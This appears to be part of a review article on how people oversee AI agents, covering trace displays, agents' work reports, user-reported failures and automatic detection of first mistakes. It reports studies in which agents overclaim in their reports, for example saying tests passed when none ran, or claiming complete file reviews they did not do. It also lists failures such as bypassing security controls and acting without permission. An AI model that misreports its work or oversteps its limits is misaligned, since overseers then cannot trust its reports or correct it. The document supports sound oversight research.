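Each design had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The times also include thinking aloud. But people's explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process looked reasonable. Looking up the ticket prices, multiplying by the number of visits and subtracting the cost of a pass is a sound method even if one of the prices is a guess.

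For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people judged four answers with this display and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The published averages imply the counts in the first two rows:

| | Standard trace | New display |
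|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements with the new display were right answers that people no longer rejected. They caught errors faster with the new display, but were more confident in the wrong answers they missed.

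The ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers added them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly listed as met still got a green tick. Such a tick looks like the result of a check but only repeats the agent's account. It would be more useful if it meant that a person or program had compared the result with another source.

The study had too few participants to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

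*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) also found that its visualisation saved time, with people identifying key elements of a trace 38% faster. This would help an operator who has little time to make a correction, but finding an element is easier than recognising that it is wrong.

### What agents leave out of their reports

Many operators skip the trace and read the agent's closing report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such reports with the recorded actions in thousands of coding sessions. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that covered every action would be as long as the log, but the agent chooses what to leave out.

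They also sorted the steps in each plan, log and report into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and compared the sequences. Reports resembled the logs when agents followed their plans, but the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. A user who relies on the report is therefore least likely to notice large departures. The measure is coarse, because a typical report made only four claims, and a report can follow the plan's order without being false.

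Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing the plan, log and report together, and marking any claimed result that no logged action verified. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained no test run, only searches through the test files.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports, or 37%. They also examined 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, though the agent had often done real work. One agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on had examined the old version.

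Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a claim that a program can easily check. They asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files and recorded which files the agents opened. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line found only in that file.

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 |
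| It left some unopened and disclosed this | 152 |
| It left some unopened and didn't mention it | 213 |
| It left some unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 |

The reports were therefore misleading in 80% of the incomplete reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. These reports made the agents look successful but left users worse off, whether or not anything like a motive lay behind them. Training may encourage such reports if it rewards work that looks finished.

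A display could show this gap with a counter, such as "38 of 52 files opened", taken from the record of the agent's actions. The user wouldn't have to read the trace or trust another model. An opened file may be mostly unread, so a count of lines read would be better.

Other claims need more interpretation. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The human annotations may share some of the detector's errors, but the comparison suggests that telling a checker what to look for helps considerably.

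Yang and colleagues also want each claim of success to name the version the agent checked, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. The office worker would then read that the invoices agreed with 209 matched orders and that nobody had checked the other three. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether such reports help people make better decisions.

### The failures users expect to miss

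Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked which failures users encounter and how easy they think these are to notice. They drew up 23 categories from Reddit posts about AI agents, then had a language model search 163,487 posts for examples. It found 6,623, which fall into seven groups:

| Group | Example | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | The agent keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
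| Adherence | It departs from the approved plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | It reports actions it never took | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | It takes a serious step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | It sounds more certain than it should | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | It reveals private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | It passes the check but misses the purpose | 1.9% |

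These shares reflect what people chose to post about, so a failure that nobody noticed won't appear in them. The researchers therefore surveyed 73 experienced users. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. They then showed each person scenarios from five categories. Excessive flattery or apology was familiar to 13 of the 16 people who rated it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

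Users generally rated the more serious failures as harder to notice. These included bypassing security controls, taking consequential steps without permission, giving sub-agents too much authority and reporting work that the agent hadn't done. By contrast, users can see flattery in the agent's replies.

However, the study measured expectations, and nobody had to find a failure. People may rate a failure as more serious because they imagine it going unseen. Those who had experienced a failure also rated it as easier to notice, but anyone who had missed it would have said they hadn't experienced it.

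Mittal and colleagues propose grouping an agent's actions by goal and sub-goal instead of by time, and showing screenshots or short video replays afterwards as evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's report. They haven't tested either idea. For the invoices, a heading such as "bill every order: 209 of 212" would show at the top that some orders were skipped. A heading such as "match orders to customers: done" would make the skipped orders even harder to notice than they are in the original log, so the heading has to state a result that the user can compare with the goal.

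Independent evidence helps only if it measures something the error would change and people look at it. A screenshot of the shopping cart would have corrected the person who believed it held three items. But a screenshot of the desktop after Claude Cowork's clean-up might have shown only that it was tidy. Comparing the number of photographs before and after would have shown that photographs were missing. In the second trace study, some participants missed errors because they hadn't opened all the screenshots.

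### Finding the first mistake automatically

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes *VibeTrace*, a display that marks failed steps in a long trace and lets the user start a new branch from an earlier step. The marks let one user click through three errors without searching the whole trace: a limit on web searches, a shell command with too many arguments and an invalid tool call.

But a failed step may only be a symptom. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, only 35% of mistakes in the agents' actions, such as invalid commands, were new. The rest followed from something earlier, often a false belief that hadn't produced an error message. A software agent got the next step wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. An operator who starts a new branch just before the first visible failure may therefore keep the mistake that caused it. A marker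 for failed steps would flag nothing in the invoice log.

Rahman and colleagues built the TRAVERSE benchmark to test whether models can find the first mistake in an agent run. It contains 1,423 runs with 44,341 steps in total, and even the leading models usually missed the exact step where the mistake occurred.

A display can be useful even if it marks only the approximate location of a mistake. GPT-5.5 located the mistake to within three steps in 49% of the failed software runs and 54% of the failed computer-use runs. Highlighting seven steps, its guess and three on either side, would therefore include the mistake about half the time, and an operator can read seven steps much faster than a whole trace. Highlighting won't work well for failures that build up gradually, however, and about 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake.

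Scout, the small model that did better than the leading ones, has 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 1,904 labelled runs. It also worked on scientific data analysis, which wasn't part of its training.

To test whether this made agents more reliable, the researchers had Scout choose the best of several attempts at each task:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Best attempt according to Scout |
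|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer use) | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biological data analysis) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The largest gain is seven or eight of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. The method suits work that an agent can repeat in a test environment. The office worker can't let an agent email her customers five times and keep the best attempt, though she could have it prepare five drafts. The researchers hope a model like Scout could stop a mistake during a run, but they tested only how well it chose among finished attempts. They also didn't test whether people find more errors when a display includes Scout's markings.

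Such markings could create the same false confidence as the green ticks. In TRAVERSE, 51% of the software runs contained a mistake. The published detection rates imply that about 46% of the runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 found no mistake still contained one. For GPT-5.5 the figure was about 29%, but nearly four in ten of its alarms were false. The display should therefore show the checker's miss rate, not a green tick, beside each run the checker leaves unmarked.
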